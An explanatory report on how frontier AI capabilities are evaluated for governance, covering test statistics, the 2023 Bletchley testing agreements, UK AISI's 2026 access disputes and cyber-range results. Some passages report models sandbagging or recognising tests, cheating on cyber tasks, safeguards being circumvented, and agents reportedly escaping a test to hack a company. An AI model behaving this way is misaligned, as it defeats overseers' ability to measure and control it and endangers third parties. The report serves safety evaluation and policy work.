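# Evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI models as a basis for international governance and standards

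## What a capability evaluation is and what can be inferred from it

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model tasks, such as answering questions about virology or breaking into a practice computer network, and scores the results. AI companies have long used such tests to track progress and compare products. Since the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments have also used them to judge whether new models are dangerous. They have also tried to test models jointly and agree on common methods.

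Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model can write prose and code, read images and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job. These abilities emerge during training on very large amounts of data, without engineers building in each one, so even the developer has to test a finished model to learn what it can do.

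### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into computers. "Hacking ability" is too vague to test, so the institute has to choose something more specific. It might test whether the model can exploit buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, allowing an attacker to corrupt the program or take it over. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) treat this narrowing as a separate step between the broad concept and the test, and criticize AI researchers for tending to skip it. When researchers skip it, readers can't tell what a score of 40% measures.

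The institute next chooses the tasks, perhaps a hundred small programs, each with a planted flaw. It also needs a check for success that a computer can run, such as whether the model's input makes the program crash. Finally, it has to specify exactly what it is testing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the model's version, the route of access, the settings, the tools and the computing budget in this specification. For practical purposes, a model with a debugger is a different test subject from the same model without one.

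The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out the ability the evaluator wants to measure. A model that declines to write attack code may still be able to write it, so evaluators often ask the developer for a version without trained refusals. They may also build a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in many steps.

Models produce their output partly at random. The same task can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and a careful evaluator therefore runs each task several times. A program scores the runs where it can; where the output needs judgement, human experts or a second AI model do it. (Carro and colleagues' framework advises against a grader from the same model family, because models tend to favour their own kind of output.)

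The last step condenses all the runs into a reported score, and the choice of score matters. A model that solves a task in one run out of five has an average success rate of 20%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The average is the relevant score for a company that wants a dependable assistant, while a bank that expects attackers who keep trying should look at the chance of at least one success. Published scores often lack a margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

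### The kinds of test

Hacking tasks of this sort are one of several kinds of test that policy documents group together under "evaluations".

| Kind of test | What the evaluator does | Question at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Puts a fixed set of questions with known answers to the model | How much does the model know, compared with other models? |
| Agent task | Gives the model tools and a goal that takes many steps | Can it carry a job through by itself? |
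| Expert red-teaming | Has specialists attack or probe the model and adapt as they go | What is the worst that skilled people can get out of it? |
| Uplift study | Compares people who have the model's help with people who do not | How much more can people achieve with it? |
| Propensity test | Puts the model in situations where it could behave well or badly | How is it likely to behave when it could do otherwise? |
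| Safeguard test | Attacks the refusals, filters and monitoring around the model | Can a user get harmful help despite the protections? |

Question benchmarks are cheap and allow comparison across models. Once the best models all score near the top, a state called saturation, a benchmark no longer separates them. Scores can also overstate or understate capability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that developers can train towards any task precise enough for a benchmark, which inflates scores. They also observe that an agent that could do a job may fail it because of a rate limit or a badly built web form, which lowers scores.

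Red-teamers can follow up whatever looks promising, which no fixed test allows, but their results depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how long they keep going. Red-teaming also tends to stop too early to estimate risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teamers usually finish once the model has produced something harmful, and rarely check what a motivated person could have managed with an ordinary web search. Uplift studies make that comparison, but there are few of them because they need human participants and take weeks or months.

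What a model can do (its capability) may easily differ from what it tends to do (its propensity). A model may be able to deceive its user but hardly ever do so, or do so only in circumstances that no tester thought of. The safeguards around a model are separate from both. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for measuring dangerous capabilities, distinguishes three quantities: what a model knows, how well it resists attempts to extract that knowledge, and how harmful its answers are. Measuring knowledge alone overstates the risk, since a knowledgeable model may refuse to answer. A high refusal rate can hide a few answers that are useful to an attacker. The severity of answers is undefined for requests that the model refused. The three quantities have different units, so evaluators cannot simply add them up into a danger score. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the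 safeguard results matter much less, because users can remove the safeguards.

### From score to decision

Basing a decision on a model's score requires inferring that the score shows a particular ability, that the ability poses a particular risk, and that the risk calls for a particular action. Each inference needs an assumption that the test does not supply.

Treating a test score as evidence of an ability requires assuming construct validity (the test measures the ability it claims to measure) and adequate elicitation. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, stress that even this first step is an inference rather than a direct measurement, because anyone who takes it already presupposes some theory of what being capable at the task means.

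Inferring risk from ability requires a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and at which steps AI help would make a difference. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a poor result is reassuring only if the dangerous act requires the tested skill. If attackers can succeed without that skill, failure on the test is little evidence that the model is safe. It is just as easy to overestimate risk from a good result, because a model can score well on written questions about laboratory methods and still be of little use to a novice working in a lab.

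The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI developers, describes common ways that companies handle this step. In a relative assessment, a developer shows that the new model scores below an older one that it already judged safe to release. This assumes that the earlier judgment was right and that the benchmarks track the dangerous skill. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as practical laboratory work, and the developer tests whether the model can supply it. This assumes that the experts picked the right obstacle. In a threat simulation, people carry out a harmless version of a large part of a harmful process, some with the model and some without. This method relies least on assumptions but costs the most.

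The final step, from risk to action, usually depends on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires something specific, such as stronger safeguards. This assumes that the threshold is set at the right level and that the required action lowers the risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, there is no established way to check a developer's own decision about acceptable risk before release. Some developers leave a margin by setting an "alert threshold" below the level they fear, because outsiders may put more effort into elicitation than the company did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one such framework half marks on this point because the company did not argue that its own elicitation matched that of likely attackers.

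Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish these assumptions, defend them before outside experts, and halt development if the defence fails. Unlike the halt, publication is not a demanding requirement, and without it outsiders cannot tell which assumptions the conclusion depends on most.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

A model that exploits a flaw in a test program is able to exploit that flaw, but a failure shows only that the model did not do so under those conditions. Much of the difficulty in using evaluations for governance comes from this asymmetry, because developers and regulators most want to establish that a model cannot do something dangerous, and that finding has to rest on failures.

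Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose a model fails a task in all of 10 independent runs. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^10. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so the ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26% at the one-sided 95% confidence level. Lowering this upper limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

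Rates well below 26% can still matter, because attackers can try repeatedly. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time, but an attacker who ran it sixty times would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

More runs solve only this part of the problem. The *p* in the calculation is the success rate with these prompts, these tools and this budget, so a thousand more runs with poor prompts would only measure more exactly how the model performs with poor prompts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skills. Project Naptime, from security researchers at Google, then put a better scaffold around the same model, which exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.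 *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found something similar on certain agent tasks, where differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

Successes also need careful interpretation. The answers may have leaked into the training data, or the model may have found a loophole in the scoring. Even a genuine success may be weak evidence of how often the model would succeed again. Kapoor's group had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. That single run shows that an agent can do the job but gives almost no information about the success rate, a limitation the group acknowledges in tests of this kind.

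### Barnett and Thiergart's limits, and what has changed since

The 2024 paper that reported the GPT-4 Turbo case was an early attempt to explain the limits of evaluations to governments. According to the paper, tests do establish lower bounds on ability, so protections must at least cover what the model has already done. Tests could also, in principle, determine the risk of misuse by people, provided evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators can have advantages here, such as a version of the model without refusals or permission to train it further, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. The paper also expresses doubt that evaluators could match a well-funded state, even with these advantages.

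The paper gives a longer list of things evaluations cannot do. They cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities, because there is no way to tell when elicitation is complete. They also cannot reliably forecast what the next model will be able to do. Developers hope to see weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones arrive, but nothing guarantees that the precursors will appear first, or early enough to leave time for a round of testing. The paper is most pessimistic about models that act on their own against their operators' wishes. For human misuse, evaluators need only find what other humans could find, but a model acting by itself might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, and might deliberately do badly on the test. Finally, evaluators test only for the dangers they have thought of. The paper concludes that evaluations should not be the main determinant of policy.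 It recommends outside audits with the same access that developers have, and "red lines" set well below the level of real danger.

Barnett and Thiergart call these limits fundamental to any approach that judges ability from observed behaviour. Two years later, most of them still hold, though the statistical limits look less severe than they suggested. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a test with no harmful outputs should shift an evaluator's belief from a given rate of harmful outputs towards half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts reduce those odds by only 23%. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test of 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds. A clean benchmark is therefore decent evidence about common faults but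 almost no evidence about rare, catastrophic ones.

Kaur's calculation also estimates how much elicitation affects the strength of the evidence. If a procedure draws the harmful output from a dangerous model nine times in ten and from a safe one only once in ten, a single attempt that fails to draw it is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts that produce no harmful output, at the 0.1% rate. The figures are illustrative, and the method assumes roughly independent trials, which would not hold for a model that recognises the test and adjusts its behaviour. They still suggest that a testing budget is better spent on better elicitation methods than on more prompts.

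Evaluators now test versions of models without refusals, give them tools, and sometimes alter their internal weights to reveal further capabilities. These methods raise the lower bound towards the model's true ability but never prove that the bound has reached it. The view that tests cannot rule out a capability was once one institute's position and is now close to common ground. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which researchers, developers and officials discussed in May 2026 at a meeting with participants from 13 countries, states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour." *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their results as lower bounds, together with the conditions of elicitation.

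The larger change is in how companies act on an inconclusive test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A rule of this kind requires safeguards unless there is evidence of safety, so an inconclusive test is enough to trigger it and no upper bound on the model's capabilities is needed. Barnett and Thiergart had also warned that after a bad test result, commercial pressure would favour quick fixes and arguments that the methods were flawed. The Singapore document gives some sign of this, as it notes that some companies revised their safety frameworks when models crossed the earlier thresholds.

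### Four uses in governance

Governments and companies put evaluation results to four main uses, and the uses differ in how much they ask of the evidence.

- **Deciding on release.** A developer, or an outside body with early access, tests a model before launch. If the case for release is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, it rests on failures, and everything above about elicitation and small numbers of runs applies.
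- **Setting safeguards.** Here a result of "cannot rule it out" is already useful. A mistaken alarm costs some money and annoys some legitimate users, which is usually easier to put right than a mistaken release.
- **Triggering legal duties.** The European Union's AI Act has made evaluation a legal matter for the developers of general-purpose models. A company can contest a legal finding, so it matters a great deal whether a second evaluator would get the same result.
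- **Informing other governments.** Few countries can test frontier models themselves. The rest depend on reports from institutes that can, and they need enough detail to judge a result that they cannot reproduce. The *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks evaluators to document the version of the system, the test environment, the tasks, the elicitation, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk.

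## The 2023 agreement on government testing and the access that followed

An outside body can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access. Governments and companies first agreed to work together on such tests at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK had set five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do. The joint research was to include evaluating model capabilities and developing new standards to support governance.

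The summit produced two agreements with different participants. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They committed to building a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks and placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers of frontier models. They did not settle who should test which models.

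A smaller group, which did not include China, took up that question on the second day. It consisted of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU, together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

### The statement on safety testing

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the outcome of the second day, is a chair's record of what the participants agreed, not a treaty. Its main clauses cover who does the testing, which risks they test for, what governments share, and what governments will do about standards.

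The statement makes developers responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments accept an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place for frontier models developed "within their countries". They can run these evaluations themselves or leave them to others, and they may work with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". The limit to models developed "within their countries" became important in 2026. Because most of the companies in the group are American, it makes the US government the main overseer of outside testing and gives the UK no claim of its own to an American model. A later sentence preserves every government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models deployed on its territory, but it does not entitle any government to test those models first.

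The tests are meant to cover potentially harmful capabilities, especially those relevant to national security, public safety and significant harm to society. They should take place before and after deployment. The statement contains no list of tests, capability thresholds or rules for what happens when a model does badly.

Governments plan to share the outcome of the evaluations with other countries where the model will be deployed, but only where they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". A short summary of results would satisfy this clause, which does not require anyone to share the model, the test tasks or the details of elicitation.

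Governments plan to work towards shared testing methods and to develop shared standards "in due course", but they name no organisation to write the standards and set no date. Their nearer-term plans are modest and cover best practices, staff exchanges and joint research.

The UK described all this in stronger terms than the text supports. According to the chair's summary, the participants had agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released", and the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. This wording leaves open who decides what is appropriate. In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the agreement historic and said that companies should not "mark their own homework". Australia's deputy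 prime minister, Richard Marles, was more cautious in the same release and thought that voluntary commitments would not mean much without more accountability.

Participants at Bletchley discussed stricter ideas but left them for later summits. Several expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. One suggestion was to presume that models are dangerous until someone proves them safe, perhaps above a certain capability threshold, so that each threshold would act as a gate before deployment. Developers would have found safety very hard to prove, because tests cannot rule out a capability. Another suggestion was that governments should test models early in training, when there is still time to change course.

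### From the statement to the first joint tests

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. According to the institute's *Fourth progress report*, the responsible ministry employed one AI researcher in June 2023, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested one frontier model before its release. In April 2024 the UK signed a memorandum with the US, which had set up its own AI Safety Institute, to work together on tests and standards.

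The next summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was wider than at Bletchley and included a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish their safety frameworks before the following summit in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They made a much weaker promise on outside testing, agreeing only to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". Their examples of external evaluators included independent organisations and their "home governments", meaning the government of the country where a company is based. The Seoul text therefore gave the UK no firmer claim to test American models than the Bletchley statement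 had.

In practice, access came through separate agreements with individual companies. The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that covered major new models before and after release. The US and UK institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings in November and December 2024. Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Claude test also covered safeguards, which the testers could routinely get around. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, while the best earlier model the US institute used for comparison solved 35%.

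This was close to what the Bletchley participants had planned. Two governments examined the models before their public release and published enough for outsiders to see which skills had improved. But the institutes had little time, and they left the release decision entirely to the companies.

### Access in 2026

The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a new emphasis on American competitiveness and foreign threats, but CAISI kept the task of making voluntary testing agreements with developers. (By October 2026 it had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".)

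For the first half of 2026, British access seemed secure. In April Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos, which the company was holding back from general release because of its hacking ability. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the government had acted on the institute's findings, and that the Bank of England was preparing to discuss the model with other financial authorities. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to submit models to CAISI and UK AISI before deployment. Microsoft said it would work with CAISI to look for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse, and to develop shared datasets and procedures that make tests easier to reproduce. It would also study, with UK AISI, how to evaluate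 high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them.

The first problem came in June, when the US temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Minval Politika's summary of Financial Times reporting, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, US authorities acted after finding a way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. The European Commission objected that security was a common problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. In August, according to the same summary, the UK's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest models.

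On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access to it. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

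Later in September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it as the policy for every new frontier model from an American company. If that is the policy, either GPT-6 Astra was an exception or US agencies had already reviewed it when UK AISI tested it. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It is less clear whether the same policy explains the case of Mythos 5.1. Some officials in London suspected that it does, and some later press reports treat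 this as fact, but Anthropic declined to comment on its reasons.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relays a Telegraph report that the White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Narayan. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The institute continued to have access to at least OpenAI's models after that. When it published cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra at the start of December, OpenAI said that the institute had worked with a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*.

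A policy of American review first may still delay the UK's access, because the US body that evaluates frontier models is small. An Associated Press report carried in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* put its funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three of the US body's senior officials would move to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

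### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Pre-deployment testing begins when a model is nearly finished, and an institute usually sees only what it needs for the test. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could watch a model while it is being developed and see any dangerous behaviour during training, which a pre-release test would come too late to prevent.

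A review of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR gives some idea of how this might work. METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It received information on training and computing power, saw results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed that this work began before the pledge and is separate from it, but called it a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work but uses free access and computing credit from the companies.

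METR saw far more than a pre-deployment tester would, but it could publish little of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relates that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

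That is a reasonable argument against publication, but a weaker one against showing the evidence in confidence to people with a duty to examine it. Byrne (2026) made this point in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* after the company declined to send his committee the full version. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The US government has meanwhile encouraged outside review through a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September. Under the accord, firms should commission independent external assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the results. The administration describes the accord as "morally binding", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

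### How far voluntary access can be relied on

The best argument for access by agreement is that it produced results quickly. The UK went from a summit statement to a pre-deployment test within months, and three years later it still has no law requiring companies to submit models. The May agreements added more companies without legislation.

Cooperation can also give testers help that a legal order might not. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off. A law could require a company to hand over such a version, but it would be harder to require engineers to explain how to get the best performance out of it. Companies also benefit from cooperation, because governments know things about weapons and hostile states that developers do not. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI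 officer, gave this as the reason tests for national security risks have to be a joint effort.

One objection to voluntary access is that whoever gives it can also withdraw it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the dispute with Washington lasted only 17 days, but conclude that UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. The dispute also showed that a request from the US government could stop OpenAI and Anthropic from sharing their models, even if the companies were willing to.

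De Zoete gave a partial answer in his letter, arguing that the institute's relationships allow it to test a range of models that represent the jumps in capability across the industry. This is a fair point when the purpose is to warn defenders, since a test of GPT-6 Astra gives the government a rough idea of what rival models can do. But such a test does not help the government assess other models' safeguards, which differ from model to model. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards for its approved users, and no test of an OpenAI model could show whether the remaining safeguards were adequate. Gaps in testing may also be systematic. Developers and their governments are likely to be most reluctant to share the models with the most sensitive capabilities, which are the models other governments most want tested.

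In an exchange reported by the Indian Express, Narayan was asked how permanent the restored access was. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident the UK would be able to test the latest generation of models. In the longer term, he said, the UK should develop more of the technology itself. He conceded most of the objection with this reply. His confidence rested on conversations with the US government, and a later administration, or the same one after another security scare, could take a different view.

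Legislation would solve only part of the problem. The UK could require companies to allow testing of any model they offer in Britain. That requirement would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which was not available in Britain, and no British law could override an American export restriction. Only an agreement with the US government could address such a restriction, and the Bletchley statement, which emphasises the country where a model is developed, is not such an agreement.

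British ministers have not ruled out a law. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the government in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The AI Security Institute does not want to impose requirements. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes developing good practice with the companies, which could later inform formal standards.

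Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest it support British testing firms, help set the requirements for certifying them, and do more research on open problems such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Much of this work could continue through another dispute. Other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software.

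The British government, by contrast, has made more depend on UK AISI. At the end of November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage their risks. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion in the G20 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The offer is valuable for countries without a testing institute, but they would be relying on access that the UK holds only by agreement.

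## Cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Some of the most detailed results UK AISI has published are on hacking. Many of its tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a weakness in a small target and retrieve a hidden string of characters. No model could complete the hardest of these before April 2025, and a year later the best models completed most of them. But each exercise tests a single skill, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to combine many skills over hours or days.

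UK AISI tests that combination with cyber ranges, which it describes as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real systems. An AI agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it over many steps without human help.

### "The Last Ones"

The range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected internal database. It starts with access to the network and uses a simple scaffold with standard hacking tools. UK AISI estimates that the whole attack would take people about 20 hours.

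AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

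A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range.

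| Model | Attempts that finished "The Last Ones" | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

### What ten attempts can settle

The intervals in the table are wide because each is based on only ten attempts. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is about 7%, the true success rate at which a model would succeed three or more times only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is about 65%, the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation for 6 successes in 10 gives limits of 26% and 88%.

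The data do not support reading the change from 3 to 6 successes as a doubling of skill. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. A single attempt shifts these rates by ten percentage points. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave GPT-5.5's first result as 2 of 10, whereas the institute's May figure was 3.

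The number of completed attacks is not enough to show that the April version of Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none of its ten, but if the models were equally good, one of them would get all three successes about 21% of the time. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is stronger evidence because it counts how far every attempt got. For the newer checkpoint, completed attacks are enough, since a split of six successes to none would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

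Defenders can act on the result without knowing the exact success rate, because one genuine success proves that the model can carry out the whole attack in these conditions. Even if the true success rate were 7%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Models sometimes break the rules of a task instead of solving it, and UK AISI found such cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff therefore read the transcripts before it publishes a score. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its results.

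The success proves less about real networks. "The Last Ones" has no defenders watching the network and lacks security tools that companies often have. The model is also not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. This is a problem of external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the test conditions, and more attempts on the same range would not solve it.

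### How Anthropic limited Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without a general release and launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Such a delay is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model.

Test scores alone cannot explain that decision. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on UK AISI's expert-level exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" as often as the April version of Mythos Preview had, yet OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. The two companies had roughly the same evidence about capability, so their different decisions must have depended on how each judged the threat and how far it trusted its safeguards.

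Some sceptics concluded from this that Anthropic had exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, they argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. The benchmark results are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because it covers only a short period in which the model had safeguards. It gives little information about what an attacker could do with the same model without them.

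### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's reasoning is easier to check because the company published capability thresholds in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, has two cybersecurity levels, High and Critical. Both refer to zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws the software's makers do not yet know about.

Under OpenAI's threshold, a model counts as High if it can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or if it can give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The second condition includes models that only assist human hackers.

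To reach Critical, a model must do the work itself in one of two ways. It can find and exploit zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. Hardened systems have added protections that make them difficult to break into. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

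Neither definition contains a number. A benchmark score can inform the classification, but someone still has to decide how many systems are "many" and how much protection makes a target "hardened".

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI first said on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations over the previous few days and on expert assessments. It then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI took these steps as a precaution, before its preliminary tests had established whether Astra had reached Critical.

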